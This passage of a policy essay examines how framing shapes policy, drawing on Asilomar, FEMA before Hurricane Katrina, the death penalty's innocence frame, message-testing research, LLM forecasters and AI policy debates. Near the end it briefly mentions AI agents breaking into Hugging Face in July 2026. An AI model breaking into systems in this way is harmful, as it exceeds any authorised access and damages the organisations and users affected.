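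The safety rules turned out to be stricter than necessary. By 1977 researchers had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. None of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote, about 15 years after the conference. The scientists may still have been right to be careful, given what they knew in 1975.

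The outcome on weapons was worse. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was already planning secret weapons work with the new technique, and later ran a large programme in breach of the treaty. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the programme, but it might have made more scientists doubt the treaty, which had no system of inspections. The organisers had given the treaty as their reason for not discussing weapons.

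### Terrorism and disaster planning before Katrina

Emergency managers have long favoured an "all hazards" approach, in which governments prepare for what most emergencies have in common, such as evacuations, power cuts and people who need shelter. After the attacks of September 2001, the rival frame was that the United States mainly had to prepare for terrorism. Under that frame, preparing for disasters is partly a job for the police, because they can prevent an attack but not a hurricane.

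The Homeland Security Act of 2002 put FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security. The Heritage Foundation notes that a national security commission had proposed something similar in February 2001, so the idea predates the September 11 attacks, though the attacks probably explain why Congress took it up. FEMA lost its independence in March 2003. Its director, Michael Brown, complained that it was also losing money to other agencies because "terrorism was the issue du jour", as PBS reports.

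*A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, describes how the terrorism frame affected which agencies did what work. President Bush had wanted FEMA to run all preparation for terrorism. Congress instead gave much of it to an office from the Justice Department that had closer ties to the police. In 2003 Tom Ridge, the secretary of Homeland Security, moved most grants for states and cities to that office too. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 had told FEMA to write the national plan for responding to emergencies, but the department first gave that job to the Transportation Security Administration, which hired a contractor.

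The frame also appeared in the grant conditions, which required most grants to have a terrorism purpose. Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, asked for money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. The department refused. Alabama held about 50 training exercises a year. It said the funding rules made almost all of them about terrorism, although the state expected hurricanes and tornadoes.

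In April 2005 Dave Liebersbach, president of the association of state emergency managers, warned a House subcommittee that if hurricanes like those of 2004 struck in five years, "we will fail the way we are going". Hurricane Katrina hit four months later, flooding most of New Orleans and killing more than 1,300 people, many of whom had waited days for help.

### How far the terrorism frame was to blame

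The House inquiry found that the department and the states were not ready for a catastrophe on this scale. It reports that emergency managers along the Gulf coast blamed the separation of preparation from response, the loss of experienced staff, and poorly trained national response teams. Perrow's *Using Organizations* argues more broadly that the Bush administration shifted FEMA's focus from natural disasters to terrorism and let its capacity for disaster relief decay. Government Executive's *Lawmakers may fight for FEMA's freedom* (2005) adds that the grant rules weakened efforts to limit damage before disasters. In the early 1990s, FEMA had bought flooded land in the Midwest and turned it into a flood barrier, which protected the remaining homes when the water rose again. Jane Bullock, FEMA's chief of staff under President Clinton, said states could no longer do their share of this work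 because they had been told to spend their grants on counterterrorism.

But the inquiry also collected evidence on the other side. Grants in 2004 paid for more than $1 billion of equipment that was useful in any disaster, most of it for communications. The department wanted local emergency services to have 36 capabilities, and government auditors found that 30 of them applied to other disasters as well as terrorist attacks. A former head of the grants office said that some cities misread the rules and didn't ask for things they could have had. New Orleans did ask for the boats, however, and they were inexpensive.

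FEMA also continued to prepare for hurricanes, and in 2004 it sponsored an exercise about a devastating storm hitting New Orleans. It had been in the new department for more than a year when several hurricanes struck the Southeast that autumn, and Liebersbach called the response a success. He credited programmes from before the reorganisation and expected their benefits to fade. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test because it fits both a good response in 2004 and a bad one in 2005.

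There are several competing explanations for the failure.

- **The size of the storm.** The House inquiry thought that the federal response was in some respects larger than ever, and would have succeeded in a lesser disaster.
- **The levees.** Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* reports that a programme to strengthen them nearly stopped in 2004 for lack of money, as defence and security took priority. Engineers later found serious design faults as well, which no amount of FEMA planning could have repaired.
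- **Bad management.** *Reassessing FEMA and Its Role* puts poor performance by managers alongside an obsession with terrorism, misguided budgets and a bad structure.
- **Scattered responsibilities.** Heritage Foundation's *Making FEMA Stronger* blames the 2002 law for spreading preparation across the department, which could have caused trouble whatever threat the department had in mind.

The loss of FEMA's remaining preparation work can be ruled out as a cause of the failed response to Hurricane Katrina, though it is often blamed. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced the change in July 2005, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* dates its start to 1 October, a month after the storm.

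The terrorism frame probably made the response worse, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence is strongest for the grants, where the frame led fairly directly to a rule, and the rule to a missing boat. It is weaker for FEMA's loss of staff and money, which a badly run merger might have caused anyway.

In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress returned most of FEMA's preparedness work to the agency but kept it within the Department of Homeland Security. The terrorism frame survived the disaster, much as belief in the missile gap persisted after the figures no longer supported it. The 2006 grant rules allowed states to prepare for any kind of catastrophe, but only through activities that also helped against terrorism.

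### How the innocence frame was measured

For decades Americans argued about the death penalty mostly on moral and constitutional grounds. Supporters said some murderers deserve to die, and opponents said the state shouldn't kill. The innocence frame is about whether courts can use the death penalty without executing innocent people, a concern that can also trouble people who support the penalty.

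Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun set out to measure the innocence frame's rise and effects in *The Discovery of Innocence and the Decline of the Death Penalty* (2007), a paper presenting work from their 2008 book, *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*. They read the abstracts of all 3,939 stories that the New York Times indexed under capital punishment from 1960 to 2005. For each story, they recorded which of 65 arguments it mentioned and whether its tone favoured or opposed the penalty. Each year's "net tone" is the number of favourable stories minus the number of opposing ones.

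The topic of a story about the death penalty largely predicted its tone. Among stories that took a side, those about morality divided almost evenly, while 81% of those about fairness, the theme that includes innocence, opposed the penalty. Net tone fell from +36 in 1992 to −105 in 2000, when the newspaper ran 235 stories on the subject. Prisoners cleared in the later years received, on average, more than 13 times as many stories as those cleared before the innocence frame took hold. This is good evidence that journalism changed as well as the courts.

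### From news coverage to death sentences

Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun (2006), in *Public Opinion*, combined 270 surveys into one index of support for the death penalty. Question wording varies between polls, so they tracked how the answers to each repeated question changed over time and averaged the changes. Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, peaked at more than 35 points in 1996 and fell by almost 20 points over the next decade, though a majority of Americans still supported the penalty. The tone of the news appeared to explain more of the recent change than the falling murder rate did.

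Jury decisions changed more than public opinion did. American courts imposed 317 death sentences in 1996 and 128 in 2005. Baumgartner and his colleagues estimated what drove the yearly number with the following equation, in which every figure on the right comes from the previous year.

Death sentences = 22.9 + 0.316 × death sentences + 0.453 × net tone + 5.06 × net support + 0.817 × homicides in thousands

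The full version also adjusts for 1973 and 1975, when Supreme Court decisions disrupted sentencing. According to the equation, ten more favourable stories lead to 4.5 more death sentences the next year. Each year, 31.6% of the previous year's level persists, so the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.316), or 1.46, times the first year's. Net tone fell by 141 stories between 1992 and 2000, which gives 141 × 0.453 × 1.46, or about 93 fewer death sentences a year.

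This estimate is imprecise. The 0.453 has a standard error of 0.137, so the 95% interval for the total effect runs from about 38 to 149 sentences, even if the carry-over rate is exactly right. For comparison, the whole range of homicide totals since 1960 corresponds to only about 20 sentences, and that effect may be zero.

Jurors may have reacted to courts' repeated discovery of innocent people on death row rather than to the news. Baumgartner and colleagues added the number of exonerations to the equation and found that it had no separate effect. But exoneration data begin in the 1970s, so they had to drop the earlier years, and in the shorter period the effect of tone was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate was only slightly smaller, at 0.36 or 0.43 depending on how they counted exonerations. Jurors also learn about exonerations mostly from the news, which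 makes the two explanations hard to separate.

### Doubts about the cause

Two political scientists who reviewed the book in 2009 liked it but had reservations. Sarat called the chapter on death sentences the least successful, because tone explained more than homicides did but still not very much. Shapiro thought judging the overall tone of a story was too subjective and noted that most people got more of their news from television. He was more concerned about the use of national figures, since states and local juries make these decisions. National coverage and national sentencing can fall together even if juries didn't change their minds in the places where people saw the new coverage.

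The equation also omits other factors, including the option of life imprisonment without parole, which more states gave juries during the same years. Polls show that support for the death penalty drops when people are offered that alternative. A juror who chose it may never have thought about innocence. If the option spread while coverage was turning critical, some of its effect would appear in the equation as an effect of the news.

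Baumgartner and colleagues found signs that death sentences also affect public opinion, so their estimate of opinion's effect on death sentences is probably too high. Their tests showed no sign that death sentences affect tone.

The timing mostly supports the claim that the innocence frame reduced death sentences. Sentences began to fall in 1997, when critical coverage had barely started to grow, so the coverage can't have started the decline. But most of the fall came after 1998, when Sarat counts 302 sentences, only 15 below the peak. The claim seems likely to be right, though the estimate of 93 is less likely to be.

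If so, the frame affected what people did more than what they said they believed, the reverse of the result of most framing experiments. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest this is because a pollster asks about murderers in general, while a juror has to decide about one defendant and may fear making an irreversible mistake.

### What the innocence frame left open

The innocence frame leaves open whether the state should execute people who are certainly guilty, so someone who accepts it can try to fix the system instead of abolishing it. In 2005 Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, used the concern about executing innocent people to shape a bill that would have brought the death penalty back. It would have required scientific evidence such as DNA, and a jury with "no doubt" of guilt. The legislature rejected it.

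Some governments did go further. Illinois governor George Ryan stopped executions and commuted every death sentence in the state. New Jersey abolished the penalty in 2007 and New Mexico in 2009. Courts nationwide imposed fewer than 50 death sentences a year in the decade from 2015. However, more than half the states still have the penalty, and juries' doubts about new cases don't protect people already sentenced. In 2025 states carried out more than 40 executions, the most in over a decade.

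### Where the cases agree and differ

All three frames changed policy by giving someone something specific to do. NIH could assign an experiment to a type of laboratory, a grants officer could reject a request for a boat, and a juror could vote for a prison sentence. Other factors also contributed to each change. Scientists had chosen NIH before they met at Asilomar, a commission had proposed moving FEMA before the attacks, and juries were gaining an alternative to the death penalty.

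| | Recombinant DNA | FEMA | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the frame win | The scientists who ran the meeting | The president and Congress, after an attack | Lawyers, students and journalists, over several years |
| What changed | Conditions on research money | An agency's place in government, and conditions on grants | Jury decisions, mostly under existing laws |
| How policymakers could correct it | NIH relaxed its rules as evidence arrived | Congress repaired part of the damage after a disaster | States can change their laws, but each jury decides afresh |
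| Evidence that the frame mattered | The conference record | Testimony and grant decisions | Statistics over 45 years |

The harm done by leaving an issue out of a frame depended partly on whether anyone else was dealing with it. When the innocence frame took over the death penalty debate, churches and civil liberties groups could still argue that executions are wrong. The scientists at Asilomar left weapons to a treaty, which was a poor safeguard, but they had no power to provide a better one. FEMA was the main federal agency for natural disasters, so when its parent department turned to terrorism, no other agency was ready to take its place.

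These cases are also famous because something large happened after the frame won. Like the study of state AI bills that passed, they can't show how often a winning frame affects policy.

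## Whether the effect of a frame can be predicted

It is easier to explain why a past frame succeeded than it would have been to predict its success. An advocate choosing a frame has to forecast how it will change opinions and what law, if any, will follow. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of forecasts about opinions, but forecasts about laws are much harder to score because nobody can observe how a bill would have done if it had been framed differently.

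### Guessing which message will persuade

Political professionals are bad at telling persuasive messages from weak ones. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested 172 written messages on 21 issues. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the messages came from real sources, such as advocacy groups' voter guides, and that 23,167 people took part in the experiment. Some read messages on three issues, a control group read none, and everyone then gave their opinions. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages would work.

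Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting the effects of messages, even though 91% of the practitioners had worked on messaging. Members of the public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners weren't meaningfully more accurate. Experience and expertise in the issue didn't help either.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects. Seven messages are also too few to show that experts would be as accurate on another subject.

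If people can't judge a message by reading it, a rule about its features, such as preferring positive messages or ordinary speakers, might still work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) looked for such rules in 146 experiments that American campaigns had run through a testing company called Swayable. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, on more than 500,000 respondents. The study used the company's complete archive of these tests, so campaigns couldn't leave out advertisements that had failed.

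| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The figure of 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text. In all three sets, the spread was roughly half the average, so one advertisement was often about 50% more effective than another.

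Almost none of the advertisements' features predicted which advertisements would succeed. Assistants had rated them for tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts and other features, but only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushier" advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but didn't reliably change how they planned to vote. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to in 2020, which is a reason to distrust any lasting rule about the best way to talk about AI.

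Hewitt and colleagues concluded that campaigns should test their advertisements instead of guessing. In their simulations, a campaign did best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on tests. Three of the eight researchers worked for Swayable, which sells such tests, and another used to work there. The simulations assume that advertisements keep their relative strength outside the survey, but that their effects are much smaller. The researchers put effects in a real campaign at about a hundredth of those in a survey, so a gain of 1.5 points would shrink to 0.015 points.

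### Language models as forecasters

A campaign that can't afford a large experiment might use a language model to predict the result. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters.

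A revised version of the study has since appeared in *Nature*. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that its forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone.

A model can achieve a high correlation across a mixed archive partly by distinguishing strong kinds of treatment from weak ones, which is easier than ranking five messages on the same topic. The model's correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments for the same purpose, and were about the same as those of pooled expert forecasts.

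Other results are mixed. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that language models predicted the results of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. How impressive 78% is depends on how varied the results were. If, for example, 70% of the experiments had found the effect their designers expected, always predicting that effect would have been 70% accurate.

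*The AI interviewer* describes a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as who is reading. For example, a message about children might work better on Republicans than on Democrats, and legislators care more about that difference than about the national average.

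Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a language model on data from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. On studies it hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% more closely than the same model's did before the training.

A model can match people's answers closely and still get the effect of a message wrong. Suppose 60% of people support a law without reading a message and 62% support it after reading one. A model that predicts 61% and 60% is within two points both times, but it predicts that the message lowers support when it actually raises it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) makes this objection in its title. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data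 in social science experiments* studies a safer use, which is to add a model's predictions to data from real people.

Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable on new issues and fast-moving events, and AI policy involves both. A model trained before July 2026 would have no data on the break-in at Hugging Face or how people reacted to it. It might still help an organisation reduce 50 draft messages to ten before paying to test those ten on people.

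### Why the best-testing message disappoints

Even a well-run test overestimates the effect of the winning message. Suppose an organisation tests five messages in favour of an AI law. Their true effects have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test measures each effect with a standard error of 1.5 points, roughly the precision of a survey with 2,200 people in each group.

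The measured effects vary more than the true ones because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 points. If the effects and the errors both follow bell curves, the highest of five results will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to gain about 2 + 1.16 × 1.8, or 4.1 points.

Part of that lead is luck, since a message is more likely to win if the error in its measured effect happened to be favourable. The shrinkage formula removes the part probably due to luck. Here *m* is the mean of the true effects, *τ* is their standard deviation and *σ* is the standard error of the test.

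Expected true effect = *m* + [*τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (measured effect − *m*)

The fraction in brackets is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. On average, only 31% of the winner's 2.1-point lead over the mean is real, so its expected true effect is about 2.6 points. It is still the best choice, because a message picked at random would gain 2 points on average. But the expected improvement from testing is about 0.6 points, rather than the 2.1 points the results suggested.

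The table shows what happens with more messages or a more precise test.

| Messages tested | Standard error | Winner appears to gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 18 | 1.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |

Testing 18 messages rather than fewer finds a more effective message but overstates its effect by more. Reducing the error to half a point removes most of that overstatement but requires nine times as many respondents per group.

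To use the formula, an organisation needs to know the mean and spread of the true effects, and five noisy results are too few to estimate either well. Political advertisers can get both from an archive like Swayable's. No comparable public archive seems to exist for messages about AI, so an organisation would have to borrow figures from other subjects, as the example does by setting the spread at half the mean. The reported effects of the winning messages in the AI tests described earlier probably need a similar reduction, though nobody can say exactly how large.

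### Once opponents reply

Most message tests show people one side of an argument. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested what happens when people hear both. Some of their participants read about a proposal to limit urban growth, with different combinations of arguments for and against it. The researchers had checked beforehand which arguments people found strong. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and its economic cost was a strong argument against it.

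A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but strong arguments on both sides largely cancelled out. Framing could still shift opinion when a strong argument competed with a weak one. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, so repeating a weak one didn't make up for its weakness.

To predict the effect of a frame, a campaigner also has to predict how opponents will reply. The meta-analysis *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies and their impact on public support* found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support for it by about as much as evidence that it works raises support. If a test shows that support for an AI audit law rises four points when people read that audits catch dangerous models, opponents could probably lower it by a similar amount with evidence that audits miss them. The studies in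 that analysis couldn't estimate how large either effect would be when both messages are circulating.

Research on climate policy gives reason to doubt the advice to talk about something nearer to people's lives. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested whether Americans would support cuts in greenhouse gases more if they heard about benefits other than a safer climate, as many advocates thought. In two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total, they tried justifications based on innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, and health. They concluded that these were unlikely to increase support, and that reducing climate risk should remain the main argument.

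A more recent test gave slightly better results. The research notes *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes* describe a 2026 megastudy of the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, but none raised donations to environmental causes, and one backfired.

The plan to talk about jobs instead of extinction resembles the climate idea closely enough that its supporters should worry. It may still do better, because fewer people had settled opinions about AI in 2025 than about climate change in 2016. The failure to raise donations also fits a wider problem with predicting behaviour from attitudes. In recent experiments, AI chatbots that tried to persuade people raised petition signing by 19.7 points, but the researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. An organisation that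 wants people to call their senators should therefore measure calls, or something close to them.

### How rarely Washington changes the terms of a debate

A message that persuades the public still has to change how lawmakers and lobbyists argue about a bill, and that seldom happens. The best evidence comes from the research project behind *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a paper from the same project, counted how often advocates or events reframed an issue.

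The researchers randomly sampled lobbying organisations and asked each lobbyist about their most recent issue. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the legal definition of a boat. They interviewed 315 people, including opponents and officials, about the arguments being used. After 18 to 24 months they spoke again to one participant on each issue and checked documents and news coverage. They called a reframing complete if a new frame had come to dominate the debate, and partial if it had only joined the older ones.

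Four of the 98 issues had been reframed, three partly and one completely. That is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 10%, so reframing was rare even allowing for chance.

- **Roads in national forests (partial).** The Bush administration disliked rules that banned new roads but believed that the law prevented it from simply scrapping them. It argued for local control instead.
- **Bankruptcy (partial).** A dispute over whether anti-abortion protesters could use bankruptcy to avoid paying damages tied up a broader bill.
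- **Internet sales taxes (partial).** Shops began to argue that it was unfair for online rivals to avoid a tax that they had to collect.
- **The telephone tax (complete).** Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish an old tax. The economy then weakened, and the debate turned to the $5 billion a year that the government would lose.

In the one complete case, a weak economy changed how the issue was framed, and the companies that had started the campaign lost. Phrases such as "partial-birth abortion" are famous because they worked, and nobody counts the slogans that failed.

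Opponents are the most obvious obstacle. Lobbyists on each side of the debate over fuel-economy standards for cars could describe the other side's arguments in great detail. Congress also moves slowly, so neither side could win with a new description before the other had time to answer it.

Organisations also build up evidence for their arguments over time. Lockheed Martin had spent years collecting evidence that its C-130 transport plane was useful and good value, and it would have had to start a new argument without that evidence. Groups in a coalition also have to agree on what to say. When environmental groups and car manufacturers both wanted less sulphur in petrol, they had to avoid arguments that would have set them against each other. If an unsympathetic party is in power, a lobby may do better to wait for an election than to look for a new argument.

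The researchers didn't count attempts to reframe an issue, so the 4% figure isn't a success rate. Many of the issues were also old when the interviews began, so the study offers little evidence about how an issue gets its original frame. AI policy is younger and may be easier to redescribe. Two years is also short compared with the decade or more that the public image of nuclear power took to change. Even so, the fight over preemption looks much like the 98 issues. Supporters of preemption added children, creators and electricity bills to their case between 2025 and 2026, but the argument was still about whether Congress should override state laws.

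One lobbyist's framing may matter less than the framing a whole side shares. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) distinguish one lobbyist's frame from the collective definition of an issue, which no individual controls. *Framing by the Flock* (Junk and Rasmussen, 2019) studied lobbying in the news on 50 issues in five European countries. Frames backed by a whole camp of like-minded groups affected whether advocates succeeded, while frames that individual advocates voiced alone did not. Yet the groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium used many different frames, perhaps because they only had to remove a clause.

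### Three predictions about AI frames

People have made predictions about AI frames that are now old enough to grade against events up to early December 2026.

In 2023, after an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, some people working on AI risk argued that calling for a pause was bad politics and that regulation would be easier to win. They were right about adoption, since no American legislature has required a pause, while three states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. But if they meant that a pause was unpopular, they were wrong. In one survey, 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, although 70% wanted AI regulated the way medicines are.

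Calls to slow down also won attention in September 2026, and there is no good evidence that they reduced the votes for milder bills. Demanding a pause may even make an audit look moderate. The prediction was right about adoption and wrong about public support, and its claim that demanding a pause does harm remains unproven.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could encourage corner-cutting and make conflict more likely. American officials did adopt the race frame, and the defence secretary openly put speed first, but the United States and China also planned a channel for AI incidents. The warning was right about the direction of some policies. It was only partly successful as a prediction, because it named no date or measurable result and would have been hard to prove wrong.

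In June 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update suggested that child safety could help federal preemption get through Congress. Neither child safety legislation nor preemption had become law by early December, and the current Congress ends in January. The prediction is failing, though it was hedged with "could". Its weak point was the assumption that because child safety is popular, a deal trading it for preemption would be popular too. Some family groups wanted to see what they would have to give up before they agreed.

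All three would have been more useful with an outcome and a deadline. For example, anyone could check a prediction that, by the end of 2027, no American state will have a law in force that lets officials block the release of a frontier model.

### What can be forecast

A policy's opponents are the easiest thing to predict, because they are usually the groups that would bear its costs. Insurers opposed Colorado's insurance law, and a trade group for technology companies objected to Illinois's audits. An advocate can list such groups before choosing a frame and prepare for their objections. The list won't be perfect, since OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported Illinois's audits two years later.

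Party reactions are fairly predictable when a bill touches a subject on which the parties already disagree. A sponsor who names racial discrimination as the problem should expect less Republican support than one who names children's safety. This forecast applies to most members but can fail for an individual bill, as it did for a Republican bill in Utah that the White House helped to stop.

Forecasters can also identify the clause least likely to take effect. Three of the bills discussed earlier reached a governor with a limit on what AI companies could release: SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and California's AB 1064 on children's chatbots. None of those limits took effect. Three bills from two states are a small sample, but they support a more confident forecast than any message test does, and that forecast doesn't depend on the frame. In general, policy is also more likely to stay the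 same than to change. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

Timing is much harder to predict. Nobody could have known in the spring of 2026 that AI agents would break into Hugging Face in July, or that a researcher's resignation would alarm lawmakers in September. Even forecasts a week or two ahead are risky, as the stalled Senate talks on AI safety showed that month.

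Current methods also can't predict how much a frame will affect a vote, especially when the result depends on one or two people. Even perfect polling on the 2025 moratorium would not have shown whether Marsha Blackburn would stand by her compromise.
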